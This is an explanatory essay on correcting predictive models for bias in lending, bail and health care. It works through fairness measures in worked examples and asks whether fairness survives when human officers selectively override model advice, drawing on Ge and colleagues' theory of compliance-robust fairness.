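# Whether correcting a model for bias makes decisions fair when people have the final say

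## How models are corrected for bias and how people use them

Banks, courts, employers and hospitals use models to predict, for example, whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a patient will develop cancer. A model learns from past cases. If those cases reflect unequal treatment, or include few people from some group, the model's errors and recommendations may be uneven across groups. Computer scientists have published methods for correcting this since about 2009, in a field called fair machine learning. Most of this work concerns the model alone, but in practice the model's output often goes to a person who may decide otherwise. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a workshop report from the Computing Community Consortium in the United States, points out that fair output does not necessarily lead to fair decisions.

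In a simple lending example, 200 people apply to a bank for loans, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Sixty of the group A applicants would repay, and 40 of the group B applicants would. The bank's model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 that estimates their chance of repaying, and it recommends approving everyone above a cut-off. A loan officer looks at the score and the application and decides. A decision that a person makes after seeing a model's output is a joint decision, and it is also an override if it differs from the model's recommendation. A fairness intervention is a change to the model's data, training, inputs or outputs that is meant to reduce differences in how the model treats groups, so the term does not cover changes to how the officer decides.

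### Where the correction goes

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 papers on correcting models for bias. Researchers changed the training data in 123 of these papers, the training procedure in 212 and an already trained model in 56. Some papers used more than one of these approaches.

Reweighing is a simple correction to the data. Say the bank's past loans show the same mix as its applicants, with 60 of 100 repaid in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. If repayment had no connection with group, each group would have 50 repaid loans. The bank therefore gives every past loan a weight equal to the expected count divided by the actual count. A repaid loan gets 50/40 = 1.25 in group B and 50/60, about 0.83, in group A. The weights are reversed for defaults, which get 1.25 in group A and about 0.83 in group B. Mistakes on the heavier records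 count more during training, and in the weighted records both groups repay equally often.

The bank could instead leave the records alone and change what the training procedure minimises, from prediction error alone to error + λ × gap. The gap is a difference between the groups in, say, approvals, and λ is a number the designer picks. When λ is 0, this penalised model is the same as the ordinary one. As λ grows, the procedure gives up more accuracy for a smaller gap.

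To correct the outputs, the bank keeps the scores as they are and sets a separate cut-off for each group, for example 0.60 for group A and 0.52 for group B. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out how to choose such cut-offs while losing as little accuracy as possible. Their method needs only the score, the group and the eventual outcome of past cases, so it suits a bank that buys its scores from a credit bureau and has no access to the model. Whether to correct the training data or the outputs depends largely on which of them one has access to, as *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) explains.

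Another common step is to remove group membership from the model's inputs, which makes the model group-blind. A group-aware model takes membership as an input. Hardt and colleagues consider removal ineffective on its own because other inputs can reveal the group. For example, the languages an applicant speaks at home may reveal it almost perfectly. Reweighing and penalties can be used with a group-blind model because they need group membership only during training, but separate cut-offs require knowing each applicant's group when the decision is made.

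### Three measures on one table

Suppose the uncorrected model's recommendations turn out as follows. "Repayers" are applicants who would repay if they got the loan, and "defaulters" are the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Repayers | 60 | 40 |
| Defaulters | 40 | 60 |
| Repayers the model would approve | 48 | 24 |
| Defaulters the model would approve | 10 | 6 |
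| All recommended approvals | 58 | 30 |

A real bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate part of this table.

Demographic parity requires that every group receive favourable decisions at the same rate. If Ŷ = 1 means an approval, then Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A) must equal Pr(Ŷ = 1 | B). The model would approve 58 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, a gap of 28 percentage points, so it violates demographic parity. Such a gap between groups, in decisions or in errors, is called a disparity.

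Equality of opportunity requires only that people who merit the favourable decision, here the repayers, receive it at the same rate in every group. The model would approve 48 of 60 repayers in group A (80 per cent) and 24 of 40 in group B (60 per cent), so it fails this requirement by 20 percentage points.

The criterion of equal error rates, which Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds, covers defaulters as well as repayers. Both kinds of error favour group A. The model wrongly refuses 20 per cent of repayers in group A and 40 per cent in group B, and it wrongly approves 10 of 40 defaulters in group A (25 per cent) and 6 of 60 in group B (10 per cent).

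When groups repay at different rates, these requirements generally cannot all hold. A rule that approves the same share of repayers in each group, and the same share of defaulters, will approve a larger share of the group with the higher repayment rate, unless it approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate. CCC adds that such impossibility results apply to any decision process, including one run entirely by people.

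So someone has to choose which measure to use. Hardt and colleagues argue against demographic parity because a perfect model, approving exactly the 60 people in one group and the 40 in the other who would repay, would fail it. They also object that a bank could pass it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. But their own measures depend on the recorded outcome, which they concede may be unreliable or biased. When it is, demographic parity has the advantage of not depending on it.

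They also used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to calculate how much of the maximum profit a lender would keep under each rule, assuming it profits from applicants with at least an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting. A single race-blind cut-off kept 99.3 per cent, equality of opportunity 92.8, equal error rates 80.2 and demographic parity 69.8. Equalising error rates reduces profit because the lender must classify everyone as poorly as the group for which the score works worst. It also requires two cut-offs per group, with applicants between them approved at random. Under the race-blind cut-off, the most profitable of the four rules, black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. All of these calculations assume that the cut-off determines the decision and no loan officer can depart from it.

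### Where the person comes in

Banks can place the officer at different points, and the placing settles which decisions the officer is able to change.

In the simplest arrangement, the model gives the officer a score as advice, and the officer decides every case and may ignore the score. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 empirical studies, counted 131 sequences of interaction between people and AI. In 67 of them the advice appeared together with the case, and in 28 only after the person had made a first judgment. The order matters somewhat, according to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024). People who judge first rely less on wrong advice, but experts who judge first also make less use of advice that is better than their own judgment.

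A model can instead set a default, which takes effect unless someone steps in. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied lenders who relied on machine-generated credit scores. They gave a random half of the lenders a slider for adjusting the score. Regulators have long monitored this kind of discretion. The Office of Thrift Supervision, in its *Examination Handbook* (2007), instructed inspectors of American savings banks to request the number of "high-side" and "low-side" overrides. In a high-side override, the lender refuses an applicant who scored above the cut-off, and in a low-side override, it approves one who scored below it.

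With a shortlist, the model selects some of the applicants and a person chooses among them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) mentions "culling a large pool" as one use for a model that runs before a human makes the decision. If the bank had money for only 30 loans, the model might send the officer the 60 best applicants out of 200. The officer cannot lend to anyone left off the list. A balanced list also doesn't guarantee balanced lending, because the officer could still pick 25 applicants from group A and 5 from group B when the list has 30 from each.

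Finally, a model may decide the clear cases and pass the hard ones to a person. It refuses everyone below a lower cut-off, approves everyone above an upper one, and leaves those in between to the officer. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study by the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes banks that mark applications green for approval, red for refusal, and yellow for review by a risk analyst. Most of these systems use fixed if-then rules and no machine learning. Madras and colleagues propose a refinement called "learning to defer", in which the choice of cases to pass on depends on the person's accuracy and bias as well as the model's uncertainty. If the analyst is even worse than the model at judging some kind of applicant, the model should decide those cases.

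In every arrangement, the decision an applicant receives depends on how people respond to the model's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. HIIG saw a risk of both in the same banks, where some employees did not know whether the system they worked with ran on rules or on AI. Once a bank has corrected its model, an officer who accepts every recommendation passes the correction on in full, while one who ignores every recommendation cancels it. Selective compliance means following the advice in some cases but not in others. If that pattern differs by group, a fair model can lead to unfair decisions.

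### What would count as more equitable

People who call an outcome "more equitable" may mean that the gap in decisions between groups has shrunk. They may mean a smaller unwarranted disparity, which is a difference in decisions between members of different groups who have the same true outcome. Or they may mean that the worse-off group now gets better results. Three changes to the bank's approvals show how much these meanings can differ.

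| | Approvals, A | Approvals, B | Repayers approved, A | Repayers approved, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 58 | 30 | 80% | 60% |
| Approve 28 more defaulters in B | 58 | 58 | 80% | 60% |
| Refuse 12 more repayers in A | 46 | 30 | 60% | 60% |
| Approve 8 more repayers and 9 more defaulters in B | 58 | 47 | 80% | 80% |

Approving 28 more defaulters in group B closes the overall gap in decisions but doesn't help group B's repayers, who still fare worse than group A's. Refusing 12 repayers in group A removes the unwarranted disparity among repayers and reduces the overall gap from 28 points to 16, but no one in group B benefits. Only in the last row do more of group B's repayers get loans. The bank also makes nine bad loans in that case, because it cannot perfectly distinguish repayers from defaulters, and it is doubtful that those nine borrowers are better off.

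Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the pattern in the third row levelling down, and they argue that standard methods tend to produce it. Designers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness measure. The changes that reduce accuracy least are to cases where the model's confidence is lowest, and both groups contain such cases. So the method raises some people in the disadvantaged group and lowers some in the other. They ran the introductory examples from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, slightly modifying the Fairlearn example, and found this mixture in both. The usual summary figure, the difference between the groups, does not show it.

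Their example is an imagined lung-cancer screening system that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. The designers first improve detection for Black patients as far as they can without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. The only way to close the remaining gap is to relabel some white patients from high risk to low risk, which leaves more cancers undetected and helps no Black patient. The objection covers only losses that benefit no one. It doesn't apply to a bank with a fixed sum to lend, which may have to refuse someone in group A in order to approve someone in group B.

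### Compared with what

How good a joint decision looks depends on whether it is compared with decisions made by people alone, by the model alone, or by people using an uncorrected model. Suppose the bank tried all three, also had officers use the corrected model, and recorded the share of repayers approved in each case.

| Who decides | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
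| Corrected model alone | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| Officers with the uncorrected model | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Officers with the corrected model | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

When officers use the corrected model (the bottom row), the gap is 20 points. That is five points smaller than with officers alone, and repayers in both groups do better. But the corrected model alone leaves no gap, and officers using the uncorrected model leave a gap five points smaller than the bottom row's. The last comparison is more awkward for the bank because only the correction differs between those two rows. The correction widened the gap, and two fewer of group B's 40 repayers got loans.

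Each baseline suits a different practical question. For deciding whether to bring in a model at all, the natural baseline is people deciding alone, and CCC notes that even a model that fails a fairness measure may improve on the status quo. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) use this baseline in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* because an officer can always ignore the model's advice. Comparing with the model alone shows what the officers add or take away. Testing whether a fairness intervention worked requires a comparison with people using the uncorrected model.

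*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls it augmentation when assistance improves people's decisions, impairment when it worsens them, and complementarity when assisted people outperform both people alone and the AI alone. These terms refer to the quality of decisions in general. If they are applied to the gap among repayers, the bank's officers with the corrected model would show augmentation without complementarity.

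Studies of real lenders use different baselines as well. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, compared a model working alone with human underwriters and found that the model produced 10.2 per cent higher loan profits and 6.8 per cent lower default rates. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked what loan officers at a small-business lender add to profits beyond the AI's recommendations. The officers added more where they gathered "soft" information, which does not appear in the financial data, and less where their own interests diverged from the lender's. These results concern profits and ordinary lending models, so they do not show what officers do with a model corrected for bias.

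## Three views of where fairness has to be secured

In the lending example, officers working with the corrected model still left a 20-point gap between the two groups' repayers. The bank could keep the model and question the officers' overrides. It could rely more on the officers and prepare them better, because they may catch what the model gets wrong. Or it could start from the decisions that the officers and model produce together, and perhaps also ask why the two groups repay at different rates. Each approach has serious defenders. They disagree partly about what fairness is, but much of their dispute is about facts.

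### Correct the model first

Discrimination by people is hard to detect. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of them under distinctively black names. Résumés with white names received 50 per cent more calls for interview. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares the work to a covert operation. The researchers spent months collecting job advertisements every day, faxing applications and setting up telephone numbers with voice mail before they had any data. They then knew that employers discriminated on average, but not whether any particular firm did. They also had no remedy, since implicit-bias training seems to have a modest effect at best.

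Mullainathan later helped study an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. This time the researchers only had to run patient records through the algorithm and compare the results by race. Black patients received lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. The developers had measured sickness by health spending, and the United States spends less on black patients than on white patients who are just as sick. Removing the bias would more than double the number of black patients who got extra help, and the researchers and the manufacturer each built a prototype that would remove it. Mullainathan compares the algorithm to a camera that does not register dark skin, which is much easier to fix than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people.

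The baseline in this argument is people deciding alone. In Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, Mullainathan says that a biased algorithm should worry us, but that the current state of human decision-making should worry us more.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, turn this into an argument about legal proof. Someone who sues over a rejected job application has to find out how and why the employer chose. Managers may lie about that or may not know. If the employer used a model, much more is on record. Kleinberg and colleagues separate the "trainer", the procedure that learns from past cases, from the "screener", the scoring rule it produces. People choose the outcome to predict, the inputs to make available and the past cases to learn from. After that, the screener follows mechanically and cannot add bias of its own.

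That makes several checks possible. An outsider with the same data can repeat the training and see whether the firm built a worse model than it could have. A lawyer can change one fact in an application and see whether the score changes. People can also question the outcome the firm chose to predict. If the firm trained its model to predict punctual attendance and claims to value that most, its past performance reviews may show otherwise.

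All of this requires regulation. Firms would have to store the training data and every other component of the model and make them available for examination. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without regulation, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Mullainathan adds that a well-funded agency with trained auditors is needed, and wrote in 2019 that the United States had no proper regulation of this kind.

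The training data also limit how much bias an algorithm can remove. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) concludes from a formal model that an algorithm can remove the human bias in its training data only if the past human decisions were noisy enough. If recruiters always rejected a certain kind of candidate, nobody knows how those candidates would have performed. Inconsistent recruiters accept a few of them, and the algorithm can learn from those few. Without such noise, it will reproduce the bias or make it worse.

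In bail decisions, American judges choose whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the law directs them to consider the risk of misconduct in the meantime. In a 2018 simulation, Kleinberg and others ranked defendants in New York by predicted risk and found that courts could jail 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime if they detained the highest-risk defendants first. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would gain the most. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) cites the simulation as evidence that algorithms can reduce racial disparities as well as improve on the accuracy of judges, although a large drop in the number of Black and Hispanic people in jail does not necessarily mean a smaller gap between groups.

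The simulation assumes that courts follow the algorithm's ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues say only that the reduction is feasible "in principle". If judges follow the ranking for some defendants but not others, the 42 per cent figure and the racial results may not hold.

Arnold and colleagues show how precise a correction to a model can be. They compare black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning that they would behave the same way if released, and ask whether the black defendants get higher risk scores. This is an unwarranted disparity, measured in scores instead of decisions. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, the disparity Δ has a simple form:

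Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … 

Here β is the weight the model puts on an input, and Γ is how much higher that input is on average for black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential. If heavier policing has left black defendants with an average of 0.5 more prior convictions than white defendants who pose the same risk, and each conviction adds 4 points to the score, then convictions contribute 0.5 × 4 = 2 points to the disparity. The remedy is to subtract 0.5 from every black defendant's conviction count before training the model, and to adjust every other input by its own Γ. Every Γ is then zero, so Δ is zero whatever weights the model learns.

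Nobody observes how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Arnold and colleagues address this by using the nearly random assignment of judges to cases in New York City. If one judge released almost everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be close to the rate for all defendants. No judge is that lenient, so they extrapolate from the most lenient ones. A conventional algorithm gave black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points (8 per cent) higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Their corrected algorithm removed the difference and also cut mean squared error, a standard measure of how far predictions miss, by 12.1 per cent. Fairness reduced profit for the lender that Hardt and colleagues studied, but here it seems to have been achieved without making predictions less accurate. However, the gain in accuracy came from accounting for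 the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, so it does not show that removing bias will usually improve predictions.

American law may prevent the use of the corrected algorithm. Because it explicitly uses race, it could lead to a claim of disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their race). Keeping the conventional algorithm could lead to a claim of disparate impact, because it burdens one race more without explicitly using race. Arnold and colleagues regard the legal question as unsettled.

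They measured risk scores and did not test what judges do with corrected ones. In two footnotes, Kleinberg and colleagues concede that overrides bring back the ambiguity of human decisions, but reply that under proper regulation one can at least see exactly which cases were overridden. So a defender of this view can tell the bank to correct the model, log the overrides and investigate them. That is sensible advice, but the bank still wouldn't know how much of the correction will remain after its officers decide.

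### Rely on human review

A model can use only what is in its data. A loan officer may learn in conversation that an applicant missed payments during a long illness and has since returned to work, and a judge may learn something at a short hearing that is not in any court database. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, give such knowledge as one reason organisations keep a person in charge, and point out that combining it with a prediction can make decisions more accurate. Chen and colleagues' findings on "soft" information in small-business lending fit this argument.

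Supporters of human review also think that treating people fairly takes judgment about the particular case. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, opposes relying on such review but sets out the reasons for it. Judges, police officers, teachers and social workers apply public policy to individuals. They have to treat everyone by the same rules and also respond to each person's circumstances, and these obligations conflict. Public policies also have vague and conflicting goals, which someone has to weigh in each case. An algorithm applies its rules to every case and cannot adapt to situations its designers did not foresee. Many people find it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, and often they are not told about the evaluation and have no real chance to challenge the result.

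A person can also be held accountable for a decision. The supreme courts of Indiana, in 2010, and Wisconsin, in 2016, allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing, reasoning that the scores were acceptable as long as judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, the risk tool in the Wisconsin case, acknowledges that the tool makes mistakes and tells agencies to encourage staff to override it when their professional judgment differs.

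*When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives reason to doubt that technical corrections work well everywhere. Nigam Shah, Stephen Pfohl and Agata Foryciarz trained models on three large sets of patient data to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a prolonged stay or readmission within 30 days. They divided the patients by age, ethnicity, gender and race, and applied corrections based on several definitions of fairness. As intended, the corrections made error rates or the spread of predictions more alike across groups. But the predictions became less reliable, and a model that satisfied one definition failed another. Shah says that such corrections might make an algorithm worse for everybody.

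Shah concludes that a hospital with an unfair model can correct it, have clinicians make sure that patients are treated fairly, or stop using it. To illustrate the second option, Shah describes a widely used formula that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event over the next ten years. Doctors typically consider prescribing statins, which lower cholesterol, when the estimate reaches 7.5 per cent. The formula overestimates the risk for East Asian patients, and doctors who know this often use a different cut-off for them.

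The doctors in this example improve on the formula without anyone changing it. Still, Hardt and colleagues' method also produces a different cut-off for one group, and a hospital could build that into the software. The example supports human review most strongly where the doctor knows something about the patient rather than the group, because a hospital couldn't program that knowledge as a general rule.

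Shah also discusses the health-care algorithm that Mullainathan studied and agrees on the facts, but attributes the unfairness to how the algorithm was used. Shah says it was unbiased as a prediction of costs, and that the unfairness arose when a health-care provider treated predicted cost as a measure of need. Mullainathan would have the developers predict something closer to sickness. Shah worries that people assume correcting the estimate will also correct how help is distributed, an assumption Shah thinks "might be wishful thinking". A clinician who understood what the score measured could set it aside when a patient was plainly sicker than the score implied.

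Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and often give people the right to request human review afterwards. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The seven most demanding policies call for "meaningful" human input. None of them defines the phrase exactly, but together they suggest that reviewers should understand how the algorithm works, have the competence and authority to disagree with it, and routinely consider all the relevant information without relying on the score.

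A reviewer who met that standard would be a far better safeguard than an official who signs whatever the computer recommends. Evidence is needed to show whether such reviewers make decisions fairer, and Green found that policymakers rarely cite any. The Stanford group's work does not provide it, because the group tested models and not the clinicians who use them.

### Judge the whole process

Whether a model's fairness guarantee holds depends on how people use the model. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, imagine a bail tool whose makers promise that racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage if the court uses their thresholds for low, medium and high risk. A judge who follows the tool only some of the time has in effect moved the thresholds, which makes the promise much weaker. If the judge departs from the tool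 more in some types of cases than in others, the promise may not hold at all. The designers made a mistake that Selbst and colleagues call the "framing trap", which is failing to model the entire system in which fairness is supposed to hold.

In its narrow form, this view holds that the bank should measure the joint decisions, because those are what applicants receive. Gillis and colleagues assume that a person has the final say and compare the decisions that result from different kinds of predictions. In their formal model, leaving group membership out of the prediction can increase the disparity in a biased person's decisions, although it reduces the disparity when the predictions take effect directly. CCC mentions an online experiment by Green and Chen in which participants were more likely to raise the algorithm's risk estimates for black defendants. Someone who tested only the model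 would miss both effects. The view is compatible with correcting models, but it implies that nobody can know whether a correction worked until they have looked at the decisions.

Selbst and colleagues go further and consider it a category error to call a tool fair at all, because fairness belongs to social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice. One of their reasons is that fairness often depends on how a decision was made. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal. The outcome is identical, so the two cases look the same in a statistic about outcomes.

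Another reason is that the setting determines which errors matter. An employer who wrongly lets a candidate through a résumé screen loses an hour on an interview, whereas a candidate wrongly screened out has no further chance. In bail, a wrong prediction of high risk can keep someone in jail. A formula can't determine which of these errors to equalise, and the answer may differ even between two courts. People also still argue in legislatures, in courtrooms and in public about what discrimination is, and writing a definition into code means choosing a side. Selbst and colleagues regard doing so without an open process as undemocratic.

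Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, bases a programme on the distinction in philosophy and law between formal and substantive equality. Formal equality means treating like cases alike when a decision is made, while substantive equality means ending the social hierarchies that make people's cases unlike. A college that judges every applicant by the same grades and test scores satisfies formal equality, but it still passes on any racial inequality in the applicants' schools.

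Green's main case is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants in a Florida county who were not rearrested within two years, black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe and some academics replied that defendants labelled high risk were similarly likely to be rearrested whatever their race. Both sides were right about the numbers, but no tool can meet both standards unless its predictions are perfect or the groups have the same rate of rearrest.

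Green proposes changing the conditions before and after the decision, whereas most people conclude that one has to pick a fairness standard or compromise between standards. If more people in the bank's group B default because their jobs are insecure, a policy that steadied their incomes would bring the two groups' repayment rates closer together, and the fairness measures would conflict less. If refused applicants could borrow on decent terms elsewhere, a wrong refusal would hurt them less. A bank can do little of this by itself, so the broad form of the view concerns governments and institutions more than loan officers.

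On this view, adding a human reviewer can seem to make things worse. Green finds two flaws in policies that require one. First, Green reads the vast majority of research as suggesting that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. They are poor at judging which recommendations are wrong, so they reject good advice and accept bad. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the actual rate. Second, a reviewer who cannot catch errors still makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt tools they should have rejected, and front-line workers take the blame when something goes wrong.

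Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions would first have to explain in writing why it suits the decision, and give evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. The agency should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, whether or not a person reviews its output. Green does not want to ban algorithms from government or let them decide alone.

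The evidence is more mixed than "cannot" suggests. Green acknowledges an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The examples also come from tools such as facial recognition and court risk scores, and do not show how people would respond to a model corrected for bias.

People who would correct the model first also have an answer to the broad form. Kleinberg and colleagues want to separate the disparity that a screening rule adds from the disparity that already existed, for instance because some applicants went to worse schools. The two may call for different remedies, and the law may hold the employer responsible only for the first. Mullainathan agrees that better algorithms will not resolve the deep structural bias in American society. Green would say that someone who stops at the screening rule has left out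 most of the injustice. This disagreement is about how much the word "fair" should cover, so no study of how officers use advice could settle it. In practice, a hospital that has to choose patients for extra care this month cannot wait for health spending to become equal.

### What they share, and which facts are in dispute

None of these writers thinks that people are neutral, or that a model is neutral because it is mathematical. Kleinberg and colleagues call it naive, even dangerous, to equate "algorithmic" with "objective", and Green lists biased and arbitrary treatment among the well-known risks of giving officials discretion. They all accept that measures of fairness can conflict and that calculation cannot settle which to use. All also recognise, if only in a footnote, that a person who can override a model can change how fair the result is.

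They part on how often that happens, in which direction, and whether anything can be done about it. Five questions matter most.

- Does a model's fairness survive when people can override its advice? If most of it does, correcting the model achieves most of what its supporters hope for, and the bank's remaining problem is small.
- Do people override the advice differently for different groups? Officers who turn down the same share of recommended repayers in each group leave equality of opportunity intact. If they turn down more in group B, they can bring back the gap that the correction removed.
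- Do people correct advice that is biased? Human review depends on this more than on anything else. It isn't enough for reviewers to disagree with the model often. They have to disagree in the cases where it is wrong, and do so for the group it treats worse.
- Does help from a model reach every group equally? Even an accurate model could improve decisions about group A more than decisions about group B, for example because officers trust it more when the applicant is from group A.
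- Can anyone design the arrangement so that it works? Supporters of meaningful review can say that the reviewers who failed had poor training, too little time or no explanation of the score. Green would want to see evidence that better conditions help before an agency starts using the tool.

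## Whether a fair model stays fair when its advice can be overridden

When a bank's officers follow some of a fair model's advice and override the rest, their decisions can be less equal than they were before the bank had a model. Ge and colleagues worked out when this can happen and what kind of advice prevents it. Most of their results are theorems about what overrides can do, so they don't measure how often real officers and judges override a fair model in ways that make decisions less equal.

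### How selective compliance widens a gap

Ge and colleagues describe each applicant by a type x, which is the information the model has about them apart from group, and a group a, which is 1 or 0. Group 1 is the one the officer treats better when working alone. In the lending example, group A would be group 1 and group B would be group 0. They use four functions to describe how a decision is made.

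- The human policy H(x, a) is the chance that the officer, working alone, approves an applicant of type x in group a.
- The algorithmic policy M(x, a) is the chance that the model recommends approval.
- The compliance function c(x, a) is 1 where the officer adopts the recommendation and 0 where the officer ignores it.
- The joint policy J(x, a) is what the applicant gets. It equals M(x, a) where c is 1 and H(x, a) where c is 0.

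The fairness measure is equality of opportunity, so the gap is the difference between the groups' approval rates among qualified applicants, ignoring its sign.

A bank can estimate H from the decisions its officers made before it had a model, but it can learn c only after officers have used the model on real applicants. By then, some of the damage may have happened. Ge and colleagues therefore look for models with compliance-robust fairness, which means that no compliance function c makes the joint gap larger than the officer's gap without the model.

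Suppose an officer working alone approves 70 per cent of qualified applicants in group 1 and 50 per cent in group 0. One model recommends approving 80 per cent of qualified applicants in each group, and another recommends approving 60 per cent in each. Each model satisfies equality of opportunity on its own. The table shows approval rates for qualified applicants in group 1, then group 0, with the gap in brackets.

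| The officer follows the advice for | 80% model | 60% model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 and 50 (20) | 70 and 50 (20) |
| Group 1 only | 80 and 50 (30) | 60 and 50 (10) |
| Group 0 only | 70 and 80 (10) | 70 and 60 (10) |
| Everybody | 80 and 80 (0) | 60 and 60 (0) |

An auditor who tested the two models without the officers would find them equally fair. When an officer makes the final decision, the first model can remove the gap or widen it to 30 points, depending on the officer. The second leaves a gap of 0, 10 or 20 points and never widens it.

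People often follow advice only in part. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal Management Science, describes three experiments on forecasting demand in which Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people tend to take a constant weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's. The theorem that follows covers such averaging, and also officers who comply at random. The gap between the groups grows only when the officer relies on the advice unevenly. An officer who gave half the weight to the 80 per cent model for every applicant would approve 75 per cent of qualified applicants in group 1 and 65 per cent in group 0, which halves the gap.

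### Three conditions for safe advice

Theorem 1 states that a model has compliance-robust fairness if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

1. The model's own gap is no larger than the officer's.
2. M(x, 0) ≥ H(x, 0) for every type x.
3. M(x, 1) ≤ H(x, 1) for every type x.

The first condition is necessary because the officer might follow all the advice, and the decisions would then have the same gap as the model's advice. A model that approved 50 per cent of qualified applicants in group 1 and 80 per cent in group 0 could meet the other two conditions, but an officer who always followed it would replace a 20-point gap with a 30-point gap in the other direction.

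If the second condition fails, the model is stricter than the officer for some type in group 0. An officer who followed the model only for that type would lower group 0's approval rate and leave group 1's unchanged. The third condition rules out the corresponding case in group 1, in which the officer follows generous advice about one type and ignores the rest.

The three conditions are also sufficient. Under the second and third, following any piece of advice can only raise approvals in group 0 or lower them in group 1. The officer's original gap therefore shrinks or reverses. Any reversal is largest when the officer follows all the advice, and the first condition limits how large it can be.

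The conditions must hold for every type of applicant, not just on average. Suppose half the qualified applicants in each group are salaried and half are self-employed. The officer approves 70 per cent of both types in group 1, but in group 0 approves 70 per cent of the salaried and 30 per cent of the self-employed, which again averages 50. The 60 per cent model is now unsafe, because if the officer follows it only for salaried applicants in group 0, their approval rate drops from 70 to 60, the group's average drops to 45, and the gap between the groups rises from 20 to 25 points.

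According to Corollary 1, if the officer is already fair, with a gap of zero, the only safe model is one that copies the officer's decisions exactly. For example, an officer who approves 60 per cent of qualified applicants in both groups has no gap but wrongly refuses 40 per cent of them. A model that would approve 90 per cent in both groups would make fewer of these errors, but it is not safe, because the officer could follow it for one group only and create a gap of 30 points.

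### Fair, safe and accurate at once

A bank would not pay for a model that made its decisions less accurate. Ge and colleagues show that a compliance-robust model can usually avoid this. If the officer is not perfectly fair, and either approves some type in group 1 too readily or approves some type in group 0 too rarely, there is a compliance-robust model that predicts better than the officer.

Requiring the model to be fair on its own can make it impossible to find one that is also compliance-robust and at least as accurate as the officer (Proposition 1). The proof uses a deliberately simple example in which the model has only each applicant's group to go on. Suppose 90 per cent of group 1 and 10 per cent of group 0 are qualified. The most accurate model gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.9 and everyone in group 0 a score of 0.1. The officer's scores are close to these, at 0.9 and 0.05.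 A model that is fair on its own has to give everyone the same score, and the most accurate choice is 0.5. Its mean squared error is 0.25, compared with about 0.09 for the officer.

In the same example, the most accurate model is compliance-robust because it lifts group 0 slightly and leaves group 1 unchanged. Its own gap is 80 points, which meets the definition because the officer's gap is 85, but few people would call the model fair. Compliance-robust fairness requires only that the model's advice not widen the officer's gap, so an applicant in group 0 may still fare very badly.

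Ge and colleagues conclude that designers who want fairer and more accurate joint decisions may do better with a model that is accurate and compliance-robust but unfair on its own. The proposition shows only that such cases exist. If the most accurate model has no gap, and the officer leaves room for improvement, a single model can meet all three goals. Real lending and sentencing probably fall between these extremes, and the size of the conflict depends on the data. Ge and colleagues also prove that selective compliance is a problem under both demographic parity and equal error rates, so switching between these measures doesn't avoid it.

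### Simulated advice for Virginia's judges

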